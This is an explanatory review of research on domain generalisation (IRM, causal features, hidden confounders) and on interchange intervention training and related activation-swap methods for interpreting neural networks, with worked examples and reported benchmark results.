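Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four inventors of IRM, later ran a large comparison, on image datasets, of methods for *domain generalisation*, where a model has to work in an environment absent from its training data. According to Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, no specialised method in the comparison, including IRM, systematically beat ordinary training in realistic settings.

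Arjovsky and colleagues had already suggested why ordinary training might do well on images. People label most images by looking at them, so the image causes the label, and annotators everywhere do this in roughly the same way. The relation from the whole image to the label is therefore stable, and a large network trained on enough varied images can learn it. This doesn't apply when the label comes from another source, such as a biopsy for an X-ray.

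Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, argue that the specialised methods can also destroy useful information. To work in every environment, a model's features must retain everything the input reveals about the causes of the label. A penalty that pushes features to be invariant across a few environments may remove some of that information, and testing in those environments can't confirm that the remaining features will be invariant elsewhere. They note that ensembles, which combine several trained models, have outperformed ordinary training by a large margin, and argue that this is because an ensemble tends to retain more of the information.

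### Causal features against all features

If IRM's only problem were its optimisation, choosing the causal features by hand should help. Nastl and Hardt tried this on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, in which each example is a row of named measurements. The tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and each divides naturally into domains, such as US states or racial groups.

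For each task, they used published research to sort the features. For predicting diabetes, for example, they classed education, sex, marital status and former smoking as causal. They classed features such as obesity and diet as "arguably causal", because diabetes may also affect them, and high blood pressure as "anti-causal", because diabetes raises the risk of it. They then trained many kinds of model on each set of features, tuned the settings on data from the training domains, and tested the models inside and outside those domains.

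Models trained on all the features had the best accuracy both inside and outside the training domains in all 16 tasks, within error bars. Models trained on only the causal features lost less accuracy in a new domain in just one task, hospital mortality, and did so by predicting the more common answer. In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding these to the causal ones improved accuracy outside the training domains. In the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could test them, IRM and four other causal training methods never outperformed ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

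Models trained on only the narrowest causal sets are easy to beat. For predicting hospital mortality, Nastl and Hardt counted only 5 of 7,491 features as causal, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the models with causal features often did little more than predict the majority answer. The arguably causal sets are a fairer test, with 1,445 features in the hospital task. In 15 of the 16 tasks, models trained on these sets lost as much accuracy in new domains as models trained on all the features, within the margin of error. Leaving out the non-causal features therefore didn't make the models more robust, though it didn't always reduce their accuracy much.

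Nastl and Hardt also checked whether sorting a few features wrongly could explain the result, by removing or adding single features and testing 500 random subsets per task. Subsets beat the full set only in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. All of those subsets left out the skill that the question tests, which is surely a cause of the answer.

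Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that these datasets don't meet the conditions under which causal features should predict better. They looked at how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between domains in three of the tasks with the largest gaps. The relation changed most for many of the supposedly causal features, such as race and place of birth in the income task, and changed little or not at all for many of the other features. Either Nastl and Hardt had misclassified some features, or unmeasured variables were disturbing the relations. In both cases, a model should gain from the stable non-causal features.

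Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the outcome depends on one input they call causal and several they call non-causal. The model with all the inputs performed better while the inputs' links to the outcome stayed the same, but the model with only the causal input did better when the non-causal links changed sign. Because the "non-causal" inputs appear in the equation for the outcome, they are strictly causes with an unstable effect. The simulation therefore shows that which model performs better depends on how stable the inputs' effects are, regardless of what the inputs are called.

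Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theory, but they say its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs, and point out that social scientists rarely expect causal effects to be universal. For instance, smaller classes improved results much more in Tennessee than in California. So the disagreement is mostly about what a developer should do. Knowing that features with stable effects would have worked doesn't help a developer who can't identify them by carefully reading the research literature. A developer could first check stability across the training domains, as Machlanski and colleagues suggest, but that's close to what IRM does, and IRM didn't help on these tasks either.

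### Shifting hidden confounders

A *confounder* is a variable that causes both an input and the outcome. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden confounders explain both why ordinary training is competitive with IRM and why extra features help. For instance, the dataset for predicting who receives food stamps doesn't record a state's economic policies, which may affect both household income and who gets the benefit.

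For example, let X = U + noise and Y = X − 3U, where the noise has variance 1 and U is a hidden policy that equals 0 in one state and 4 in another. Within each state, Y rises by 1 when X rises by 1, but Y equals X in the first state and X − 12 in the second. If we pool equal amounts of data from both, the best straight line has a slope of −1.4, so the model learns that X *lowers* Y. Reddy and colleagues found that IRM also got the direction wrong in a similar simulation.

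X causes Y here, and its effect never changes, but the average Y for a given X changes because X also carries information about U. Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* that a shift in the confounder breaks two common assumptions at once: that the distribution of the outcome given the inputs is stable, and that the distribution of the inputs given the outcome is stable.

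Extra information about U can make predictions correct again, even if that information doesn't cause Y. In the example, each state's average X equals U, so Y = X − 3·(the state's average X) is correct in both states and would be correct in a third. This is a reason to give a model non-causal features and to let its predictions depend on the environment, whereas IRM requires one rule for all environments.

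The example shows that this can happen, but Reddy and colleagues' general theorem is less convincing. It concludes that, under hidden confounding, a model should maximise the information its features carry about the outcome within each environment. The proof combines two inequalities about shared information that, by a standard identity, can both be true only if both are equalities, so it covers only a special case. Their measurements of shifts in real data are also doubtful. For seven of eight datasets, they estimate that the environment adds about 2 bits of information about the outcome once the inputs are known, but a yes-or-no outcome can't contain more than 1 bit.

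They also compare methods by accuracy. The table shows averages from the 2025 paper beside a separate comparison from the slides for its 2026 conference presentation. The slides don't identify the data used in that comparison. XGBoost is a standard method that combines many small decision trees.

| Method | 2025 paper: inside / outside training domains | 2026 slides: inside / outside |
|---|---|---|
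| XGBoost | 85.22% / 77.00% | not given |
| Plain network | 83.64% / 73.29% | 83.67% / 80.89% |
| IRM | 71.17% / 64.89% | 67.65% / 65.48% |

The plain network's lead of 8 to 15 points over IRM outside the training domains is weak evidence for the confounding explanation. IRM is also 12 to 16 points behind inside those domains, where nothing has shifted, and its accuracy drops slightly less than the plain network's outside them. Its main problem seems to be that it fits the data badly. The 2025 paper's averages come from five random choices of settings without tuning, which disadvantages a method as sensitive to λ as IRM. Nastl and Hardt tuned each method over 50 trials, so their results are better evidence that IRM doesn't help on data of this kind.

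### When causal features should win

Nastl and Hardt set out a theoretical guarantee that no predictor has a smaller worst-case error than the one based on the direct causes of the outcome. The guarantee depends on three conditions: the data include all the direct causes, the way they produce the outcome stays the same, and the other variables may change by any amount. A missing cause can act as a hidden confounder, and if a cause's effect is unstable, the reason for trusting causes no longer holds.

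The third condition matters because a predictor with the best worst case may do worse than another in every environment that actually occurs. On Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better than shape does as long as it matches the label more than 75% of the time. If the match fell from 85% in training to 78% in use, a network that relied on colour would lose 7 points of accuracy and still beat a perfect shape classifier. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features also had the best accuracy only after a strong shift. And if domains differ only in how common each combination of inputs is, the best predictor from all the inputs is the same everywhere, so there's nothing to gain from dropping any of them.

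Causal features are therefore most promising when there is reason to expect a non-causal link to change a lot, especially to reverse. Nastl and Hardt suggest two medical cases. One is using hospital records to predict deaths from pneumonia outside hospital. A condition that gets patients urgent treatment on arrival can look protective in the records, but it won't protect someone at home. The other is predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system, which can alter how staff record a measurement without altering the patient's health. They also mention other researchers' encouraging results on photographs of wild animals, but conclude that advocates of causal methods still have to produce real benchmarks on which those methods succeed.

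## How is a network trained to compute through a chosen causal model?

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces *interchange intervention training* (IIT), which constrains how a network computes its answer. Editing examples and comparing environments only influence which features the network uses. In IIT, a developer writes a causal model of the task, chooses which activations should hold each of its variables, and trains the network so that changing those activations has the effect the causal model predicts. If this works, people can predict what the network will do by reasoning about the causal model, and can change its behaviour by changing a variable they understand.

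### Swapping activations between two inputs

Suppose the task is to add three numbers, and the developer wants the network to add the first two and then add the third. The causal model has one intermediate variable, V, which is the sum of the first two numbers. The developer also picks a *variable mapping*, such as "the first 50 activations in layer 3 hold V". (Most papers call this an alignment.)

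Training uses pairs of inputs, called the base and the source. With 1, 2, 3 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source, the steps are:

1. Run the causal model on the source, which gives V = 9.
2. Run the causal model on the base, but with V set to 9 instead of 3. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the source and save the activations that the mapping assigns to V.
4. Run the network on the base, but replace those activations with the saved ones.
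5. Adjust the weights to bring the network's output closer to 12.

Steps 3 and 4 are an *interchange intervention*. The target, 12, is not the correct answer to either input. To produce it reliably, the network has to store the sum of the first two numbers in the chosen activations, keep the third number out of them, and use them to compute its answer.

For any model M, let M(b; V ← s) be its output on base b when V is set to the value it takes on source s. With C for the causal model, N for the network and Π(V) for the activations mapped to V, the loss is:

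IIT loss = Σ_{b,s} Loss( C(b; V ← s), N(b; Π(V) ← s) )

Here "Loss" is an ordinary measure of error, usually cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. If the causal model has several intermediate variables, each has its own loss term. The developer adds these terms to the task loss, as in the general template for causal objectives. The causal model supplies the correct output for every swap, so nobody has to label the pairs by hand.

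*Interchange intervention accuracy* uses the same comparison but only counts right and wrong answers:

accuracy = share of pairs (b, s) for which C(b; V ← s) = κ( N(b; Π(V) ← s) )

The function κ turns the network's output into an answer, for instance by picking the most probable class. A thousand inputs make a million ordered pairs, so researchers usually estimate the accuracy from a random sample of pairs.

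Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero on every pair, the causal model is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning that swapping V has the same effect on the answer in both. The loss doesn't have to reach zero for this to be true, because the network only has to give the right answer the highest probability.

To reduce the loss, training follows its gradient backwards from the output. Above the swap, the network ran only once, on a mixture of activations from the two inputs, so each weight there gets one update. At the swap, the gradient splits, flowing through the copied activations into the run on the source and through the other activations into the run on the base. Both runs used the same weights, so each weight below the swap gets two updates, one from each run. In the addition example, the source run's update trains the network to put the sum of the first two numbers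 in the chosen activations. The base run's update trains it not to leave another copy of that sum elsewhere, because a leftover 3 from the base would shift the answer away from 12.

### A network that is right for the wrong reasons

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that has to decide whether both of its inputs, x1 and x2, are true. In the causal model, V1 copies the first input, V2 copies the second, and the output is true if both are. The network has two neurons, and "true" counts as 1 and "false" as 0:

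H1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2

H2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2

output = H1 + H2 − 1

A positive output means "true". The mapping assigns V1 to H1 and V2 to H2.

| Input | H1 | H2 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |

The network gives the correct output for all four inputs. With (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source, swapping V1 makes it true in the causal model. V2 is already true, so the output should be true. But the network combines H1 = 0.45 from the source with H2 = 0.50 from the base, and its output is −0.05, which means false. Each neuron depends slightly on the wrong input, and the output can't get above zero without those small contributions.

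Each of the two variables has 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 swaps. For each variable, three swaps that should give "true" produce an output of 0 or −0.05 instead. The network therefore gets 26 of 32 right, an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%. This is only slightly better than the 75% a network would get by always answering "false".

One training update on a single swap is enough to fix this. The published weights match one step of gradient descent, with step size 0.1, on the swap just described. The output was too low, so the step raises everything that contributed to it. The weight 0.45 rises to 0.501 through the run on the source, and 0.5 rises to 0.551 through the run on the base. The weights on H1 and H2 rise from 1 to about 1.02 and 1.03, and the −1 becomes −0.949. The same swap now gives 0.13, which means true, and the other 31 swaps and the four ordinary inputs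 come out right as well. (The network is too small to show the double update, since each neuron's weights learn from only one of the two runs.)

No ordinary input produces both H1 = 0.45 and H2 = 0.50, so ordinary training would never have tested this combination. The two weights of 0.05 on the wrong inputs remain after the update, so H1 still depends a little on x2. The network reaches 100% anyway because the other weights now leave enough margin.

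### Digits, commands and sentences

Geiger and colleagues tested IIT on three larger tasks and compared it with two other ways of using the same causal model. In multi-task training, small classifiers learn to read each variable from the activations mapped to it, and the network's weights change to make this easier. In data augmentation, a program combines parts of two inputs into a new input, which the causal model labels.

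The first task, MNIST-PVR, uses pictures of four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid. The top-left digit is a pointer to the answer, which is the top-right digit if the pointer is 0–3, the bottom-left digit if it is 4–6, and the bottom-right digit if it is 7–9. In the training pictures, 1, 2 and 3 never appear at the top right, 4, 5 and 6 never appear at the bottom left, and 0, 7, 8 and 9 never appear at the bottom right. The test checks whether the network answers correctly when they do. The causal model has a variable for the digit in each quarter of the picture. Geiger and colleagues mapped these variables to the four quarters of an early layer of ResNet18, a standard image network.

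| Training method | Test accuracy | Interchange intervention accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00% | 20.60% |
| Multi-task | 0.00% | 20.50% |
| Data augmentation | 90.90% | 92.00% |
| IIT | 93.93% | 94.85% |
| IIT + multi-task | 96.01% | 96.64% |
| IIT without typed swaps | 0.09% | 16.88% |

All six networks scored above 99% on the training data. The standard network had presumably learned that the answer is never 1, 2 or 3 when the pointer selects the top right. Multi-task training didn't help on its own, which fits the earlier evidence that a variable can be easy to read from a network without controlling its output.

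The last row of the table uses ordinary swaps, which replace a quarter's activations with those of the same quarter in another picture. A *typed* swap can use the activations of a different quarter, since all four hold the same type of variable, a digit. Without typed swaps, IIT fails like standard training. No training picture has a 2 at the top right, so an ordinary swap can't put one there, but a typed swap can bring one from the bottom left. Data augmentation can do this too, by pasting quarters of the actual pictures. So most of the improvement comes from seeing digits in new positions, and the fair measure of what IIT adds is its 3-point lead over augmentation. A small lead isn't surprising, since the swap happens so early in the network that it is not very different from pasting the pictures.

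In the second task, ReaSCAN, the network gets a command such as "walk to the yellow square" and a small grid world, and must produce the sequence of moves. The causal model extracts the target's size, colour and shape from the command, finds the target, computes its horizontal and vertical distances, and outputs the moves. Geiger and colleagues mapped size, colour and shape to 25 activations each in the part of the network that reads the command, and each distance to 50 activations in the part that produces the moves. The table gives the share of test cases in which the whole sequence was correct.

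| Training method | New colour–shape pair | New size–shape pair | New direction | Longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0% | 41.7% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| Multi-task | 76.9% | 39.5% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| IIT | 74.1% | 65.7% | 0.3% | 10.2% |
| IIT + multi-task | 80.4% | 74.8% | 14.7% | 25.8% |

IIT helped the network combine familiar words in new ways, such as "small cylinder" when many training commands had mentioned big cylinders and small squares but none had mentioned a small cylinder. On new colour–shape pairs, though, multi-task training did about as well. Performance on the last two tests stayed poor even with the best method. One places the target to the south-west of the agent, which never happens in training, and the other requires 11 to 13 moves when training never required more than 10. Interchange intervention accuracy was also low on these two tests, at 11.8% and 8.5%.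 The network followed the causal model in familiar conditions but mostly stopped following it outside them, so it had not learned a general version of the model.

The third task, MQNLI, is an artificial version of natural language inference. For example, the pair "every baker happily eats some stale bread" and "some angry baker does not eat some bread" is labeled a contradiction. The causal model first computes the relation between the verb phrases, here that "happily eats some stale bread" implies "eat some bread", and then uses it to label the whole pair. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with this relation mapped to the activations above the first sentence's verb. For each of 50,000 base examples, they drew 20 sources and tried to choose them so that half of the swaps would change the correct label, because otherwise a network whose output did not depend on the swapped activations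 would usually have been right.

When the relation was mapped to layer 6 or later, IIT brought both ordinary accuracy and interchange intervention accuracy to nearly 100%. Data augmentation, which replaced the verb phrases in the sentences themselves, also produced perfect answers, but its interchange intervention accuracy was very low, so the network had not learned the intended structure. It may still have represented the relation elsewhere, since the test changes only the activations that the mapping assigns to the relation. But changing those activations to control the network would have had the wrong effect, and its correct answers would not have revealed this.

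A developer who uses IIT therefore needs both a causal model and a good place in the network to put it, and finding that place is partly trial and error. For the digits, only an early layer worked, because later layers no longer keep the four quarters separate. For BERT, the first few layers gave worse results. For ReaSCAN, Geiger and colleagues found that the choice of mapping and the way they paired the inputs both made a substantial difference.

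### Other sources for the required output

In these three tasks, the researchers wrote a short program that determines what the network should output after a swap. Later researchers have used other sources for this target output.

| Purpose | Network trained with swaps | Source of the required output after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Compress a language model | Versions of BERT with 3 or 6 layers | The larger model after the same swap |
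| Explain a sentiment classifier | Copies of 12-layer BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and a recurrent network | The classifier's output for an edited review |
| Teach a language model about letters | T5-small, with about 60 million weights | A program that rearranges letters or looks up words |
| Predict blood sugar | 13 small connected modules | A simulator of the body |
| Explain classifiers of images with text | An explainer with about 450 million trained weights | The classifier after the same swap |

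*Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) applies this training to compression. *Distillation* trains a small network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Here the teacher, a 12-layer BERT, takes the place of the causal model. In one example, the base is "I ate some ___" and the source is "The water ___ solid". After the same swap of middle-layer activations in both networks, the teacher fills the base's gap with "pizza" and the student with "salad", so training moves the student towards "pizza".

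For the 6-layer student, the swaps lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 15.69 to 13.59. They also raised the average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 75.8 to 76.7. The 3-layer student gained more, with perplexity falling from 29.51 to 24.85 and the GLUE score rising from 67.4 to 69.4. These gains are consistent but modest. An ordinary 6-layer student that other researchers trained on about 30 times as much text scored 79.6 on GLUE. The swaps also don't make the student any easier to understand, because IIT makes a network interpretable only if the model it has to match is interpretable, and nobody can interpret this teacher.

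Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, used swaps to explain classifiers that predict the star rating of a restaurant review. They wanted to know, for example, how a prediction would change if the review had criticised the service. Their data contain 2,299 reviews and about 13,000 edited versions in which people had changed the verdict on the food, service, noise or ambiance. They trained a copy of each classifier to match the original's output on ordinary reviews, and reserved some of the copy's activations for each concept. They also trained the copy so that, when they replaced its "service" activations with those from any review that criticises the service, it gave the original classifier's output for the version of the input review edited to criticise the service.

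For BERT, the distance between the predicted and actual change in the classifier's scores was 0.45 with the copy trained on swaps, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method. But a copy trained without swaps, using a special input token that named the change, did equally well. Asking GPT-3 to rewrite the review and running the original classifier on the result was also competitive, and for the recurrent network this did better than the copy trained on swaps (0.49 against 0.54).

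The swaps are useful because they put each concept in a known place. Wu and colleagues show this with a review that complains about loud music and tasteless decorations but praises the waiters and the pasta. They measured how much the review pushed the prediction towards "positive" through each concept's activations. In the copy trained with swaps, the figures were −0.98 for noise and +1.16 for service. In the ordinary classifier they were +0.04 and +0.26, so its noise activations did not reveal the complaint. This is only one review, and some of the effect through the service activations came from the word "delicious". The copies classified reviews about as well as the originals, so a developer could use a copy in place of the original to make the concepts easier to inspect.

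### Letters inside a language model

Most language models read text in tokens, which are often several letters long, so they don't see the letters directly. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models*, used typed swaps to teach T5-small which letters its tokens contain. For the task of reversing a string, the causal model has one variable per letter. If the base is "abc" and the source is "def", replacing the third letter of the base with the first letter of the source gives the causal model the letters a, b and d, and it outputs "dba". In the network, each letter gets 16 activations in the first layer, and training makes the same replacement in those activations. Swaps between different positions teach the network to represent a "d" the same way wherever it appears.

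The table compares the percentage of exactly correct outputs with that of ByT5, a similar model that reads text in much smaller units, roughly single letters.

| Task | T5-small | T5-small with IIT | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string, familiar tokens | 49.3 | 59.7 | 99.2 |
| Reverse a string, unfamiliar tokens | 0.3 | 28.0 | 99.1 |
| Unscramble a word, unfamiliar tokens | 2.9 | 72.6 | 74.7 |
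| Correct a spelling that depends on context | 36.6 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Find a hidden word from its definition, hardest version | 64.1 | 64.8 | 57.5 |

IIT helped on every task, but on purely mechanical ones, letting the model read letters directly worked much better. IIT was most useful when a task needed both letters and meaning. For example, "actuall" should be corrected to "actual" in "the actuall name" but to "actually" in "was actuall happy". Even there, GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and no special training for the task, scored 78.4%.

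The rows for unfamiliar tokens are also a test of control. Huang and colleagues averaged the 16 activations for each letter over many training words. When the input contained a token the model had not seen in training, they replaced it with familiar tokens and wrote the averages for the correct letters into the activations. To have the model reverse "stressed", for instance, they could write in the average for each of its letters in turn. Nobody could do this with the ordinary T5-small, because it has no known place for each letter. The model got 72.6% correct for unscrambling but only 28.0% for reversal. Still, getting a useful answer by writing human-chosen values into a network is closer to what a developer wants from control than a high score on swaps alone.

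### Expert knowledge about blood sugar

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (Esponera and Cinà, 2025) applies IIT to a medical problem, while the other applications use games, artificial sentences or benchmark data. The network predicts the blood sugar of people with type 1 diabetes 30 to 120 minutes after breakfast. The causal model is a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has accepted as a substitute for some preclinical trials. It tracks 13 quantities, such as the glucose in the stomach and the insulin in the liver. The network has one small module for each quantity, and the modules are connected in the same way as the quantities in the simulator.

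The simulator contains feedback loops. For example, glucose moves back and forth between the blood and the tissues, and insulin between the blood and the liver. The causal models IIT uses can't have loops, so Esponera and Cinà removed some terms from the equations. With this simplified simulator, IIT gave lower average errors than standard training at every time they tested, and its results varied less between training runs. But the two methods' results overlapped, and 30 simulated patients were too few for a significance test. Removing the loops also changed the correct answers that the networks were learning to predict. With the regular simulator, the results were mixed across four network designs. The best of these networks had a mean squared error of 1,340 at 60 minutes, compared with about 500 for two published models, although those were tested on fewer patients.

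Each module has its own part of the IIT loss, so a developer can see which parts of the simulator the network has learned badly, whatever the network's accuracy. The loss was highest for glucose in the blood, in the tissues and under the skin. The equations for glucose in the blood and tissues are among the most complicated, and the value under the skin depends on the value in the blood.

The main risk is that if the causal model is wrong, IIT will train the network to match its errors, as Esponera and Cinà point out. In their medical example, they used an old version of the simulator, whose predictions of dangerously low blood sugar didn't fully agree with clinical trials. A network that matched this simulator perfectly would reproduce its errors despite having excellent interchange intervention accuracy.

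### Explanations in words

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) uses swaps to train a language model to explain the decisions of a separate classifier, such as one that labels memes as offensive. The classifier's weights stay frozen. A small GPT-2 receives the classifier's internal representation of the meme and writes an explanation. A second classifier, with the same design as the frozen one's final layers, then predicts the frozen classifier's decision from GPT-2's output. At each training step, the method swaps a random 20% of the neurons in both classifiers and penalises any difference between their outputs.

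To test the result, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues altered the internal representation so that the frozen classifier changed its answer, and checked whether the explainer's answer changed in the same way. They tried four classifiers on three datasets. In 10 of the 12 combinations, the full method had a better combined score for agreement and usable output than versions without the swaps. Those versions also lacked a penalty that keeps the weights of the two classifiers similar, so the gain isn't due to the swaps alone.

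The explanations were often less like human ones. When asked whether a picture showed a storm, one classifier answered yes, and the explanation was "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues regard this as a hint that the classifier was using a shortcut. Showing it the same picture in colour would test this. The explanation could also be a poor one, because the swaps happen inside the two classifiers and affect GPT-2's wording only indirectly. Two people rated, from 1 to 5, how well 150 explanations justified the classifier's decisions. The average was 2.49 with the full method and 2.29 for a GPT-2 trained only to imitate human explanations.

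### Networks of frontier size

All of these networks are small by current standards. BERT has about 110 million weights, and the most weights trained in any of these applications is 450 million, in CAuSE. One of the classifiers CAuSE explains has 2 billion, but those stayed frozen. No published case of IIT on a frontier model has turned up, though a company could have tried it privately. *pyvene* (2024), a library for intervening on neural networks, has IIT built in and demonstrates it on GPT-2, so software isn't the obstacle.

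The causal model is a more likely obstacle, because someone can write a complete program for reversing a string but not for answering arbitrary questions or fixing software. IIT depends on the researcher to supply this structure. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) gives this as the main difference between IIT and its own method, in which a network learns to predict the effects of interventions on itself. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) object that researchers have to commit to a full algorithm before they have studied the network. They also point out that interchange intervention accuracy uses only the answer the algorithm gives after a swap. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher could instead state the rule that the answer should move to the position of the source's correct option. If the base's options are labeled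 X, C, P and A, and the source's correct option is the fourth, the answer after the swap should be A.

Their method leaves the model's weights alone and searches its activations for a place where the rule already holds, as does most recent work on larger models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, uses swaps to study how a frozen Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts. IIT is also used to build test cases. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stricter version of it to make transformers that implement a known program, so that researchers can check their methods against that program.

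Studying a frozen model avoids retraining, but the model may not contain the variable in any convenient place. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) looked for intermediate results in a multimodal model with 9 billion weights. In one problem, the second step was to add three. The experiment replaced the model's activations with those from a problem whose intermediate result was 12, so the answer should have become 15. Across 16 pairs of problems, eight layers and three positions in the text, none of the 384 swaps produced the predicted answer. With IIT, researchers would train the model until the swaps worked, but so far they have only shown this working in much smaller networks, on tasks they could specify in full.

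## What does a successful activation swap prove?

The guarantee that Geiger and colleagues prove for interchange intervention training is that if the loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, the causal model C is an abstraction of the network N, for the variable V and under the mapping Π:

C(b; V ← s) = κ( N(b; Π(V) ← s) ) for every base b and source s

The loss on a pair can't be negative, so a total loss of zero means that every pair has zero loss. By assumption, zero loss on a pair means that its two answers agree, so the answers agree on every pair.

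The guarantee holds only if every pair succeeds. If researchers test 1,000 random pairs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). The guarantee covers one variable at a time, so swapping two variables together from different sources might still fail. It also covers only the inputs in the set and the activations in the mapping.

### Activations outside the mapping

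Ordinary IIT never swaps the unmapped activations, so they can do almost anything that leaves the tested outputs correct. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a causal model that computes 3x + 2. Suppose a network computes it with three internal numbers, H1 = 3x, H2 = 5x and H3 = −5x, and outputs H1 + H2 + H3 + 2. The mapping includes only H1. Swapping H1 always gives the correct output. With 1 as the base input and 2 as the source, for example, it gives 6 + 5 − 5 + 2 = 8. But swapping H2 alone gives 3 + 10 − 5 + 2 = 10 instead of 5, so a perfect score on the H1 swaps doesn't show that only H1 matters.

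Gupta and colleagues' remedy, *strict IIT*, also swaps unmapped activations U during training and requires the answer to stay the same:

strictness loss = Σ_{b,s} Loss( y_b, N(b; U ← s) )

Here y_b is the correct answer for the base input. In the example, swapping H2 should leave the output at 5, so the loss penalizes the output of 10. The loss reaches zero only when neither H2 nor H3 varies with x, although each may still add a constant.

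InterpBench, built using strict IIT, is a set of 86 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) whose internal workings are known. Eighty-five of them carry out short programs. The other completes sentences such as "Mary and John met for lunch, and John handed the menu to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. Researchers can use the set to check whether a method for finding a network's mechanism finds the right one.

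For 16 of the programs, Gupta and colleagues also trained networks without the strictness loss. Both versions reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on validation data, but swapping parts outside the mapping often changed the answer in the ordinary IIT networks and rarely did in the strict ones. Even in the strict networks, setting unmapped parts to zero instead of swapping them could still change the output. Many researchers consider that test unreliable because zero may be an unnatural value, but the result could also mean that the intended mechanism doesn't fully account for the output.

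Strict IIT also needs a causal model of the whole task. In the earlier example of adding three numbers, a developer who maps only the sum of the first two numbers can't require all the other activations to be irrelevant, because the network has to represent the third number somewhere.

### Learning the mapping

In IIT, the developer picks a mapping and trains the network to fit it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS) for studying a finished network. DAS uses the same loss but freezes the network and trains the mapping. It can find variables that are spread over many neurons.

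Their example is another small network that decides whether two inputs are both true:

H1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

H2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

output = H1 + H2 − 1.8

A positive output again means "true", and the network gets all four inputs right. Take (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source. Swapping the first variable should make the answer true, but swapping H1 gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means false. The mapping is the problem. The network has rotated its inputs by 20 degrees, and rotating them back recovers both:

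Y1 = 0.94·H1 + 0.34·H2 = x1

Y2 = −0.34·H1 + 0.94·H2 = x2

If we swap Y1 and then convert back to H1 and H2, the output is 0.08, which means true. All the other swaps work too.

DAS finds such a rotation by gradient descent. The researcher chooses how many of the rotated dimensions each variable gets, though *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a later version that learns this number as well. When a variable gets one direction, given by the unit vector v, the swap changes the base's activations h_b to h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)·v, where h_s are the source's activations. This replaces the base's component along v with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

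Geiger and colleagues found mappings with 100% interchange intervention accuracy on two tasks, but the two results mean different things. The first task was to decide whether two pairs of objects match in the same way, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. There, the network stored whether each pair was equal separately from the objects. The second task was natural language inference with sentences that differ in one word. The causal model had a variable for whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal", but the activations mapped to this variable held the identities of the two words. Swapping both words also swaps any relation between them, so the perfect score did not show that the network had computed the relation by that point.

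### Routes that are normally inactive

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a learned direction can produce the right output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Their example is a network that copies its input x. It has three internal values, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and outputs 2·h2 + h3. The output doesn't depend on h1, and h2 is always 0, so x reaches the output only through h3.

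With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, swapping h3 gives the correct output, 5. A second swap uses a direction made of equal parts h1 and h2. The two inputs produce different values of h1, so this swap moves the activations along that direction, raising h2 as well as h1. The values of (h1, h2, h3) change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The swap succeeds even though h3, which normally carries the input, still holds the base's value.

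Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 on the task about Mary and John. They used DAS to search for a direction that encodes which name comes first, then measured how much swapping activations along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means the average preference is gone. They tried this in one layer's internal activations and in the *residual stream*, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. They then removed the part of each direction that doesn't affect the output of the weights applied to those activations. For the layer, these are its own output weights, and for the residual stream, they are weights in later components.

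| Activations swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
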